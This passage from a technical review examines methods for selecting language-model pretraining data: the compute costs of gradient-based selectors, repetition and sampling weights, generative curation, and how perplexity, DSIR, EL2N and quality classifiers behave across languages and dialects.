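OPUS, the gradient-based selector tested earlier on GPT-2, runs forward and backward passes on part of every candidate document. Fan and Jaggi found that one training step with OPUS took 4.5 times as much compute as a normal step. Over longer stretches of training, the average was 4.35 times when OPUS chose fixed-length pieces and 7.27 times when it chose whole documents. Random selection needs 28.8 GPU-hours for the full run. After that much compute, the loss on the target benchmarks was 3.52 with random text, 3.57 with MATES and 3.63 with OPUS. Comparing the methods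 only at equal numbers of training tokens would not show this disadvantage.

DAiSy adds about 5.6% to the number of training operations, not counting those needed to produce the embeddings. The encoder that produces them has about 85 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary table. If it read every token in a pool four times the size of the final model's training set, it would increase training compute by up to 80% for the 124-million-parameter model and about 16% for the 720-million-parameter one. DAiSy therefore best suits large models, where the relative increase is smaller, and repeated experiments, where developers can reuse the embeddings.

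A fixed quality filter also remains competitive. Fan and Jaggi trained the 720-million-parameter model on random text from FineWeb-Edu, and it averaged 52.15. Training on text that DAiSy selected from all of FineWeb, with a small sample of FineWeb-Edu as the target, gave an average of 51.68 when DAiSy kept a quarter of the candidates and 53.05 at its strictest setting.

Strict selection from a small pool can make a model overfit, meaning that it learns repeated text too closely and gets worse on new text. This happened in another experiment, where the models could use only 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. Random selection repeated each document about 3.4 times without hurting performance. The fixed similarity score kept one candidate in 16, so it chose largely the same documents on each pass, and the model overfitted. If the score had always picked the same sixteenth of the pool, the model would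 have trained on it about 54 times.

DAiSy had the same problem when its score relied on measurements from thousands of earlier steps. It did much better when it gave most weight to recent measurements, because a document's estimated benefit falls once the model has learned it. Merely lowering a document's score each time the model trained on it spread the selection over 80% of the pool but didn't improve benchmark loss.

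### Sampling weights instead of one cut-off

Fang and colleagues let the number of copies depend on a document's quality instead of using a single cut-off. When they had far more DCLM text than they needed, one copy of each of the best documents gave the highest accuracy, 46.1 compared with 44.4 for random selection. When they had only about twice as much text as the budget required, including up to four copies of the best documents and fewer of the others worked better.

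Recent models apply the same idea to whole sources. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a pool of more than 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources, each with its own sampling weight, and a limit of four passes over any source. A single limit is probably not ideal, since *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of repeats differs substantially between types of high-quality text. *InfoLaw* (2026) divides text into quality levels and tries to predict the loss from the mix of levels and the amount of repetition, because the usual formulas work well only when text isn't repeated.

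Marin, an open project for training language models, learns its weights from experiments. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes the process:

1. Combine 152 open datasets, which contain 25.25 trillion tokens in total.
2. Remove 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then another 13.66 billion tokens from documents that share 13-word sequences with benchmarks.
3. Sort the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality levels, which makes 200 groups. The quality thresholds differ between prose, code and mathematics.
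4. Train just over 1,000 small models, each with different sampling weights for the groups.
5. Fit a formula that predicts benchmark results from the weights, and use it to choose the weights for the large model.

A quality score still determines each document's group, but it is no longer the only basis for keeping the document. The best mathematics can be repeated many times, and messy web text can make up a small share of the data if the experiments suggest it helps. The separate thresholds also reduce the risk of discarding a whole type of text because it scores differently from ordinary prose, as selection by perplexity did with papers and code on the Pile.

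The weights are only as good as the formula's predictions. A thousand runs provide only about five results per weight, so the fit can't reliably capture every interaction between groups. The method also uses benchmark results to choose the text, and it assumes a mixture that suits small models will suit a large one. The BETR experiments suggest that a mixture chosen using small models may contain too little low-quality text for a large one.

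### More usable text from the same crawl

A developer can also avoid repetition by recovering more text from each web page. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both text extraction and filtering with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and written instructions about what makes useful training text, then either discards the page or turns it into clean text.

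From the same crawl, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters trained on its text reached up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte than models trained on either alternative. Some of the advantage over DCLM may come from having more text rather than better text.

Running a large language model over the whole web would take a great deal of compute, so Liang trained three models that need much less to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. Their combined decisions about which pages to keep matched the language model's 94.6% of the time. The text they selected also gave better results than the text the language model selected, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes.

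The system that uses less compute produced Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. A training run of 15 trillion tokens could use this corpus without repeating any text, but would need about four passes over DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens.

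## Why results change from one language to another

Most experiments on perplexity, DSIR and EL2N have used English text. In another language, a score may rank pages badly, for instance because the reference model has seen little of that language. Or the score may work well, but the available benchmarks are too hard or too poorly translated to show the improvement. Published results often don't show which of these problems occurred.

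### How the tokenizer changes perplexity

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps the common words of its main language whole and breaks words from less familiar languages into pieces. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.2. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 5. If the tokenizer cuts it into four pieces, the model might give the first piece a probability of 0.2 and each later piece a probability of 1, because no other word starts with the first piece. The word is as likely as before, but its perplexity per token is the fourth root of 5, or about 1.5.

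Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens removes this effect, and Thrush and colleagues did so to compare 90 models with different tokenizers. But loss per byte still isn't comparable across languages, because UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Gujarati letter. If English and Gujarati text have the same loss per character, the Gujarati text has a third of the loss per byte.

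The tokenizer affects perplexity even within one language. In *BERTIN* (2022), de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues compared the perplexities of a few thousand documents from a Spanish crawl with and without a tokenizer that splits words into pieces. The values were much lower with it, but the distributions had nearly the same shape. Changing the tokenizer would therefore probably affect a rule such as "keep the lowest third" less than it would affect a fixed perplexity limit.

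### Why CCNet has separate cut-offs

A model trained on little text in a language gives ordinary sentences in that language low probabilities, which raises their perplexity. Wenzek and colleagues trained their English n-gram model on about 45 times as much Wikipedia text as their Gujarati one. They found that perplexities were tightly bunched in some languages and widely spread in others, and they attribute this to the sizes of the Wikipedias rather than the quality of the web pages.

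The perplexities below are invented, for five pages of matching quality in each language.

| Page | English | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 100 | 300 |
| News report | 200 | 500 |
| Blog post | 300 | 800 |
| Forum thread | 500 | 1,300 |
| List of keywords | 1,500 | 4,000 |

A perplexity limit of 400 for both languages keeps three English pages but only one Gujarati page. Raising it to 800 keeps three Gujarati pages but also lets in the English forum thread. Keeping the lowest 60% of each language selects the same three types of page in both.

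Wenzek and colleagues set separate perplexity limits for each language, dividing its pages into equal thirds. These limits stop one language from taking up most of the selected text, but using them assumes that every language has the same share of good pages, and they can't correct a poor ranking. In the word-vector tests, accuracy fell by 15.9 points from the lowest-perplexity third to the highest in English, but by only 5.4 points in Polish. The Polish model may have ranked pages less well, or the Polish test may have been less sensitive.

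Wenzek and colleagues had Wikipedia models for only 48 of the 174 languages in the crawl, so they couldn't rank pages in the others. The pipeline also discarded some pages before ranking because it couldn't identify their language with enough confidence. English cookie notices on non-English pages made identification harder, and the program often mistook pages in smaller languages for English. Removing repeated paragraphs before identifying the language recovered many of these pages.

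Developers can also set the limit by how much text they need. *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) does this for text produced by IndicTrans2, a translation system for Indian languages. Small language models score each document, and the limit leaves just enough text for the planned training run. The score leaves out the first ten tokens, where any model's predictions are uncertain, and everything after the first 1,024, because the small models predict badly beyond that length.

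### Perplexity selection in Spanish and other languages

Wenzek and colleagues trained BERT models on the low-perplexity third of their crawl in four languages and compared them with models trained on Wikipedia. The crawl-trained models were more accurate on XNLI, a multilingual version of the MNLI task, by 2.2 points in English, 3.1 in Russian, 0.9 in Chinese and 7.0 in Urdu. The Urdu gain probably reflects the amount of text, since the crawl supplied 2.2 gigabytes and Wikipedia only 106 megabytes. They trained no model on random crawl text, so the experiment doesn't test the perplexity score itself.

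The Spanish experiment did have a random control. De la Rosa and colleagues started with 416 million documents and drew three samples of about 50 million. One was random. Another, the stepwise sample, favoured the two middle quarters of the perplexity ranking. The third gave each document a chance that fell smoothly with its distance from the median:

chance of keeping = α × exp[−((perplexity − median) / median)² / β]

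α sets the sample size, and β sets how quickly the chance of selection falls with distance from the median. Because this distance is measured relative to the median, multiplying every perplexity by the same number doesn't change the chance of selection. The formula could therefore suit languages with different typical perplexities, although differences in relative spread would still affect the result.

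They trained a RoBERTa model on each sample and fine-tuned it on four tasks.

| Sample | Parts of speech | Names of people and places | PAWS-X (same meaning or not) | XNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.51 | 86.38 | 88.00 | 77.95 | 87.21 |
| Stepwise | 96.47 | 87.49 | 86.85 | 77.63 | 87.11 |
| Smooth curve | 96.44 | 87.79 | 88.75 | 78.43 | 87.85 |

Selecting text with the smooth curve scores 0.64 points higher than random selection, and more than half of that gain comes from recognising names. With one pretraining run per sample, this is weak evidence that perplexity helped, but it agrees with the results on Dolma, where keeping the middle of the ranking also worked best.

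These scores come from models trained on sequences of 128 tokens. After a final stage with sequences of 512 tokens, PAWS-X accuracy was 89.65% for the smooth curve and 67.35% for random selection, but the two runs handled that stage differently. The random run kept the optimizer's old state and the other started afresh, and de la Rosa and colleagues suspect that this difference caused the drop. In their abstract, they also credit perplexity sampling with halving the training steps and using a fifth of the data. The random control used just as few steps and documents, so those savings don't depend on perplexity.

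### DSIR where spaces don't mark words

DSIR relies on counts of words and word pairs, and programs usually find words by splitting text at spaces and punctuation. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so this method treats the Chinese sentence 长江是中国最长的河流 ("The Yangtze is China's longest river") as a single word that may occur nowhere else in the pool. Hashing assigns that word to an arbitrary bucket, whose frequency can't be used to tell that the sentence is about rivers or China.

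Languages that build long words have a milder form of the problem. In Turkish, "ev" means "house", "evler" means "houses", "evlerimiz" means "our houses" and "evlerimizden" means "from our houses". DSIR would treat these as four unrelated entries, so each has a lower count and a less reliable frequency than the English word "house". Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in unigram cross-entropy, which also splits text at spaces. Counting short character sequences would avoid the problem, as would a program that finds word boundaries in Chinese, but the method Xie and colleagues tested includes neither.

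DSIR also needs a target set in every language, and a pool much larger than the selection. Wenzek and colleagues give the sizes of both for four smaller languages:

| Language | One monthly crawl | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 160 MB | 103 MB |
| Gujarati | 190 MB | 88 MB |
| Khmer | 154 MB | 71 MB |
| Burmese | 440 MB | 153 MB |

Xie and colleagues kept about 6% of the Pile. Keeping 6% of the Gujarati crawl would leave 11 megabytes, much less than the Gujarati Wikipedia. Combining many monthly crawls would enlarge the pool, but a developer with so little text may do better to keep nearly all of it.

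The most direct evidence on DSIR outside English comes from Thrush and colleagues' experiments with small models, in which DSIR ranked below no selection. Half of the targets were translations of LAMBADA into Italian, French, German and Spanish. In their larger runs, perplexity correlations gave consistent gains on these four translations combined. Because the pool mixed five languages, these experiments partly tested whether a method could find text in the right language. The mix also made the DCLM classifier's usual English filter a handicap.

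### EL2N in a language the model barely knows

Like perplexity, EL2N depends on how the tokenizer splits words. If a word has a probability of 0.2 as a single token and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens, its error is 0.8. If the tokenizer instead splits the word into four pieces, and the last three are fully predictable from the first, the errors are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2.

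Poor coverage affects EL2N differently because the score has an upper limit. The invented figures below assume that the model gives every token on a page the same probability, and again spreads the remaining probability thinly over the other tokens in its vocabulary.

| Page | Probability of each correct token | Perplexity | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report, familiar language | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
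| Keyword list, familiar language | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| News report, unfamiliar language | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Keyword list, unfamiliar language | 0.005 | 200 | 0.995 |

Perplexity differs by a factor of ten between the two pages in both languages. The difference in EL2N is 0.45 in the familiar language but only 0.045 in the unfamiliar one, where small errors in the score could easily reverse the pages' order. If all languages are ranked together, keeping the pages with the highest EL2N would also fill the corpus with the languages the reference model knows least, and keeping the pages with the lowest would remove those languages.

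These are predictions from the formula. Few studies have tested EL2N as a filter for pretraining text, even in English, and none shows how it ranks text in several languages.

### FineWeb2-HQ and a classifier for each language

The best-documented experiments in other languages use quality classifiers. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate classifier for each language and used the method to make FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered corpus in 20 languages:

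1. Collect up to 80,000 good examples in the language from instructions with answers, chats with assistants, and exam questions. Add equally many random web pages as bad examples.
2. Turn the first 512 tokens of each text into an embedding of 768 numbers with XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages.
3. Train a small neural network to tell good from bad, and score every page in FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb.
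4. Keep the top 10% of pages in each language.

The tests of the method used billion-parameter models trained on 119 billion tokens in each of five languages. Arabic and Danish have much smaller pools, so more than 10% of their pages were kept, which left about 70 billion tokens. The averages below are plain means of the reported task scores.

| Language | Pool, in billions of tokens | Pages kept | Unfiltered | Filtered | Tasks improved |
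|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,597 | 10% | 36.4 | 38.1 | 14 of 15 |
| French | 730 | 10% | 33.3 | 34.5 | 7 of 9 |
| German | 973 | 10% | 33.8 | 34.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Arabic | 127 | 56% | 42.8 | 43.5 | 12 of 16 |
| Danish | 108 | 65% | 35.3 | 36.0 | 2 of 3 |

In English, the same method raised the average from 43.1 to 46.0. Every language gained, but each result comes from one run per corpus, and three of the gains are less than one point. The classifier removed much less text in Arabic and Danish, so the small gains there don't show that it was worse in those languages.

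According to the abstract, filtered text can match the unfiltered baseline on MMLU with as little as 15% of the training tokens. This percentage is relative to the baseline's training length, not the size of the corpus. A model trained on roughly 18 to 20 billion filtered tokens matched one trained on 119 billion unfiltered tokens, and those 119 billion tokens are only 7% of the Chinese pool.

The result also rests on low scores. The unfiltered models scored 27.1% on MMLU in French, 27.2% in German, and 30.1% on a Chinese equivalent, while guessing would score about 25% on each. The classifier's examples of good text also included MMLU questions, so the selection partly targeted MMLU.

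Messmer and colleagues checked for copied test questions by removing every document that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. In French, this removed 0.14% of the unfiltered documents, and the average score rose from 33.3 to 34.1. Removing test questions shouldn't improve a model, so the 0.8-point rise is probably chance variation. With overlapping documents removed from both corpora, the filter's lead in French fell from 1.2 points to 0.6.

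The good examples also varied in quality from one language to another. In German, one collection consisted mostly of driving-licence questions. In Arabic, 37% of the samples in the largest collection contained unreadable symbols, and Messmer and colleagues had to remove them. The best way to use the examples also varied. Ranking pages by their closest match to a good example gave the best results in Danish and the worst in Chinese, where it did worse than using no filter.

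Filtering also seemed to affect whether training on several languages together helps. Messmer and colleagues trained one model on all five languages, with 119 billion tokens of each. With unfiltered text, it did worse than models trained on a single language. With filtered text, it did better, except in Chinese. In French, its plain average score was 0.5 points lower than the single-language model's with unfiltered text and 0.8 points higher with filtered text, so chance could explain either difference.

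### Classifiers shared between languages

Many languages have too few good examples to train their own classifier. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether other languages could supply the examples. They trained one classifier on examples from many languages, then trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of the text it selected. The table compares this classifier with one trained only on the language being filtered. Both kept 10% of pages, or 56% in Arabic.

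| Language | Unfiltered | Own classifier | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.24 | 41.90 | **42.36** |
| Spanish | 36.35 | 37.53 | **38.55** |
| French | 39.54 | **40.89** | 40.64 |
| Arabic | | 37.08 | **37.58** |

Pooling the classifier's training examples across languages helped in three languages and did slightly worse in French. Some of the gain may not come from transfer between languages, because the pooled classifier was also trained on four extra collections of chats, instructions and Wikipedia text. Changing only the random seed used to sample the classifier's examples moved the average by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic, so only the Spanish gain looks reasonably large.

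The abstract reports a gain of 1.2 points for French, but that compares the pooled classifier keeping 15% of pages with the French one keeping 10%. Nobody tested the French classifier at 15%, so the gain may come from keeping more pages. When the pooled classifier went from 10% to 15%, its French average rose by 1.45 points. About a third of that rise came from XWinograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the scores are consistent with three more correct answers out of 83.

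Stricter filtering didn't help in Arabic. Keeping 10% or 20% of the pages meant repeating the text about ten or five times, respectively, and the average score fell by roughly half a point with both classifiers. A 10% rule that suits a pool of 700 billion tokens or more may not suit one of 127 billion.

Turki and colleagues also filtered French text with classifiers trained on no French examples. Text selected by a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic gave an average score of 41.51, compared with 40.89 for the French classifier. Text selected by another, trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan, gave 40.59. Both scores were at least a point above that of unfiltered text, which is good evidence that examples in one language can help filter another. The ranking of the three classifiers is much less certain, because their scores differ by about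 as much as scores vary between seeds. Also, three quarters of the Nordic classifier's lead over the French one comes from INCLUDE, a set of regional exam questions.

Turki and colleagues suggest that training on close relatives of French may have given the second classifier grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. The classifiers' rankings of French pages are consistent with this. The Nordic classifier's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the French classifier's, and the Romance classifier's only 0.71. But the Nordic classifier in that comparison used the same collections of examples as the French one, while the Romance classifier used the extended set. The extra collections could explain the lower correlation just as well as grammar could.

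### English classifiers adapted through translation

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, needed no good examples in other languages. Their method transfers the judgements of an English classifier:

1. Translate about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English with a language model.
2. Score the translations with the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier.
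3. Train a small network to predict each score from an embedding of the original, untranslated page. Include a million English pages as well.
4. Score all the pages in each language and keep the top 10%.

Translating pages into English preserves the variety of what people write in each language, whereas translating English pages into the other languages would reproduce the English web. Translation took about 750 GPU-hours, and the final classifier can score new pages without translating them.

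The table shows average benchmark accuracy for multilingual models. The smallest model was trained from scratch. The two larger ones were already mostly trained, and only the last 50 or 63 billion tokens of their training differed.

| Final model | Unfiltered | FineWeb2-HQ | Pooled classifier | Adapted FineWeb-Edu | Adapted DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 38.52 | 40.94 | 41.21 | **41.41** | 40.87 |
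| 3 billion | 44.00 | 44.96 | 45.06 | 45.01 | **45.28** |
| 8 billion | 52.85 | 53.02 | 53.36 | 53.19 | **53.44** |

The adapted classifiers did about as well as those trained on examples in each language. All the filters beat unfiltered text, but by at most 0.6 points at 8 billion parameters. That model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, so another 63 billion could change little.

In the smallest model, filtering with a version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier trained only on English pages also gave much better results than no filtering. This is possible because the embedding model gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different countries' cultures, 8-billion-parameter models averaged 59.3% when trained on text from the English-only version and 61.6% when trained on text from the multilingual version.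 The overall difference may be real, but the results for single countries are too noisy to use. For France, the score was 64.3% with the pooled classifier and 57.1% with both versions of the adapted one, which is consistent with a difference of one answer out of 14.

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adaptation itself adds no regional or cultural bias. Similar averages on two benchmarks support only the weaker claim that any such bias was too small for these tests to detect.

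For smaller languages, the evidence comes from the scores alone, because nobody trained a final model to test the selected text. In languages it hadn't been trained on, the classifier still ranked encyclopedia-like text above ordinary web pages, but all its scores were lower. As with perplexity, a single cut-off would therefore remove too much text in those languages, so the top 10% has to be selected separately for each language. Beyond the 100 largest languages, the scores nearly always correlated positively with ratings of the same pages by three large language models, but those models may perform poorly in such languages.

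### Whether the selection or the test has failed

For the smallest models in these experiments, filtering with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised average accuracy by 5.4 points on three English tasks but by only 1.7 on six multilingual ones. On ARC, accuracy rose by 10.2 points in English and by 3.5 in translation. These gains are roughly comparable across languages because the same classifier filtered both the English and the non-English data.

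The classifier picking better text in English could explain this, but so could the low starting score on translated ARC. The unfiltered model scored 25.9%, barely above guessing, and a model that can't yet do a task shows little benefit from better text. Weaker selection alone also doesn't explain the HellaSwag results, since the translated version gained 1.4 points and the English one 0.3.

Messmer and colleagues note that translated tests can miss cultural differences and contain unnatural wording. For example, text chosen from Danish websites may do little to help a model answer a question about American law that has been translated into Danish. A filter could also raise test scores by favouring text with the same translated style as the test.

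Test questions written in the language avoid some of this, but they must not appear in the classifier's training examples. INCLUDE draws on exams from many countries, and Messmer and colleagues and Turki and colleagues both used part of it as examples of good text when training their classifiers. The adapted English classifiers were not trained on it, so their matching the others on INCLUDE is more convincing than a gain by a classifier that was trained on it.

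FineTasks, a test suite from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was designed to find tasks that give a useful signal early in training. Messmer and colleagues used it for French, Chinese and Arabic. Sabolčec and colleagues chose their benchmarks in the same spirit, by training small models first and looking for three properties:

- Accuracy is clearly above guessing.
- It rises steadily as training continues.
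- The order of the models stays the same from one checkpoint to the next.

A 2-point difference in task accuracy between two corpora is meaningless when accuracy fluctuates by 2 or 3 points from one checkpoint to the next, as in 25, 27, 24 and 26%. The same difference is worth examining when accuracy rises steadily, as in 30, 34, 37 and 39%.

The format of a question can affect scores as much as its content. In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers and the model has to choose a letter from A to D. Small models often can't do this and score at chance in any language. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the list, and the evaluation program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Sabolčec and colleagues used this format for their multilingual MMLU and INCLUDE questions so that the scores could reflect what small models had learned.

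Even carefully chosen tasks provide little evidence for some languages. Messmer and colleagues had only three tasks for Danish. Their French tasks included X-CODAH, a common-sense test on which the filtered model scored 26.67% and the unfiltered one 26.33%. The difference is consistent with one more correct answer out of 300.

Unigram cross-entropy predicted well how English corpora would rank on most English benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues found that it didn't predict their ranking on the non-English questions of Global-PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Their corpora were almost entirely English, so the measure may have compared little more than the stray foreign text in each. The result therefore doesn't show how well it would rank corpora written in the language of the test.

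### Varieties of a language and their writers

A filter can also affect writers of the same language differently. Chatty blog comments fell in CCNet's high-perplexity third, so developers who filter by the same score discard them.

Judging by its formula, perplexity would penalize dialects in the same way. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly. A model trained on encyclopedia articles might give "be" a probability of 0.001 after "she", compared with 0.2 for "is". In a sentence of 20 tokens, using "be" instead of "is" would raise the perplexity by about 30%, although the sentence is grammatical in the dialect and no less informative.

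De la Rosa and colleagues had their Spanish model fill the gap in "I am late, I have to … the bus", and it produced "coger". This is the normal word for taking a bus in Spain, but in most of Latin America it means to have sex. The model also favored Spain's word for a car over Latin American ones. The researchers didn't compare these answers between models trained on random and perplexity-based samples, so the tendency toward Spain's usage may come from the crawl and not from the selection.

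Separate cut-offs for each language keep Gujarati pages from competing with English ones, but pages in Nigerian, Indian and American English normally share one ranking. A filter that keeps the top 10% of that ranking can remove far more of one variety than another without changing the benchmark average. A developer could check for this by comparing the share of each variety that the filter keeps, which requires a way to recognise the varieties but no extra training runs.
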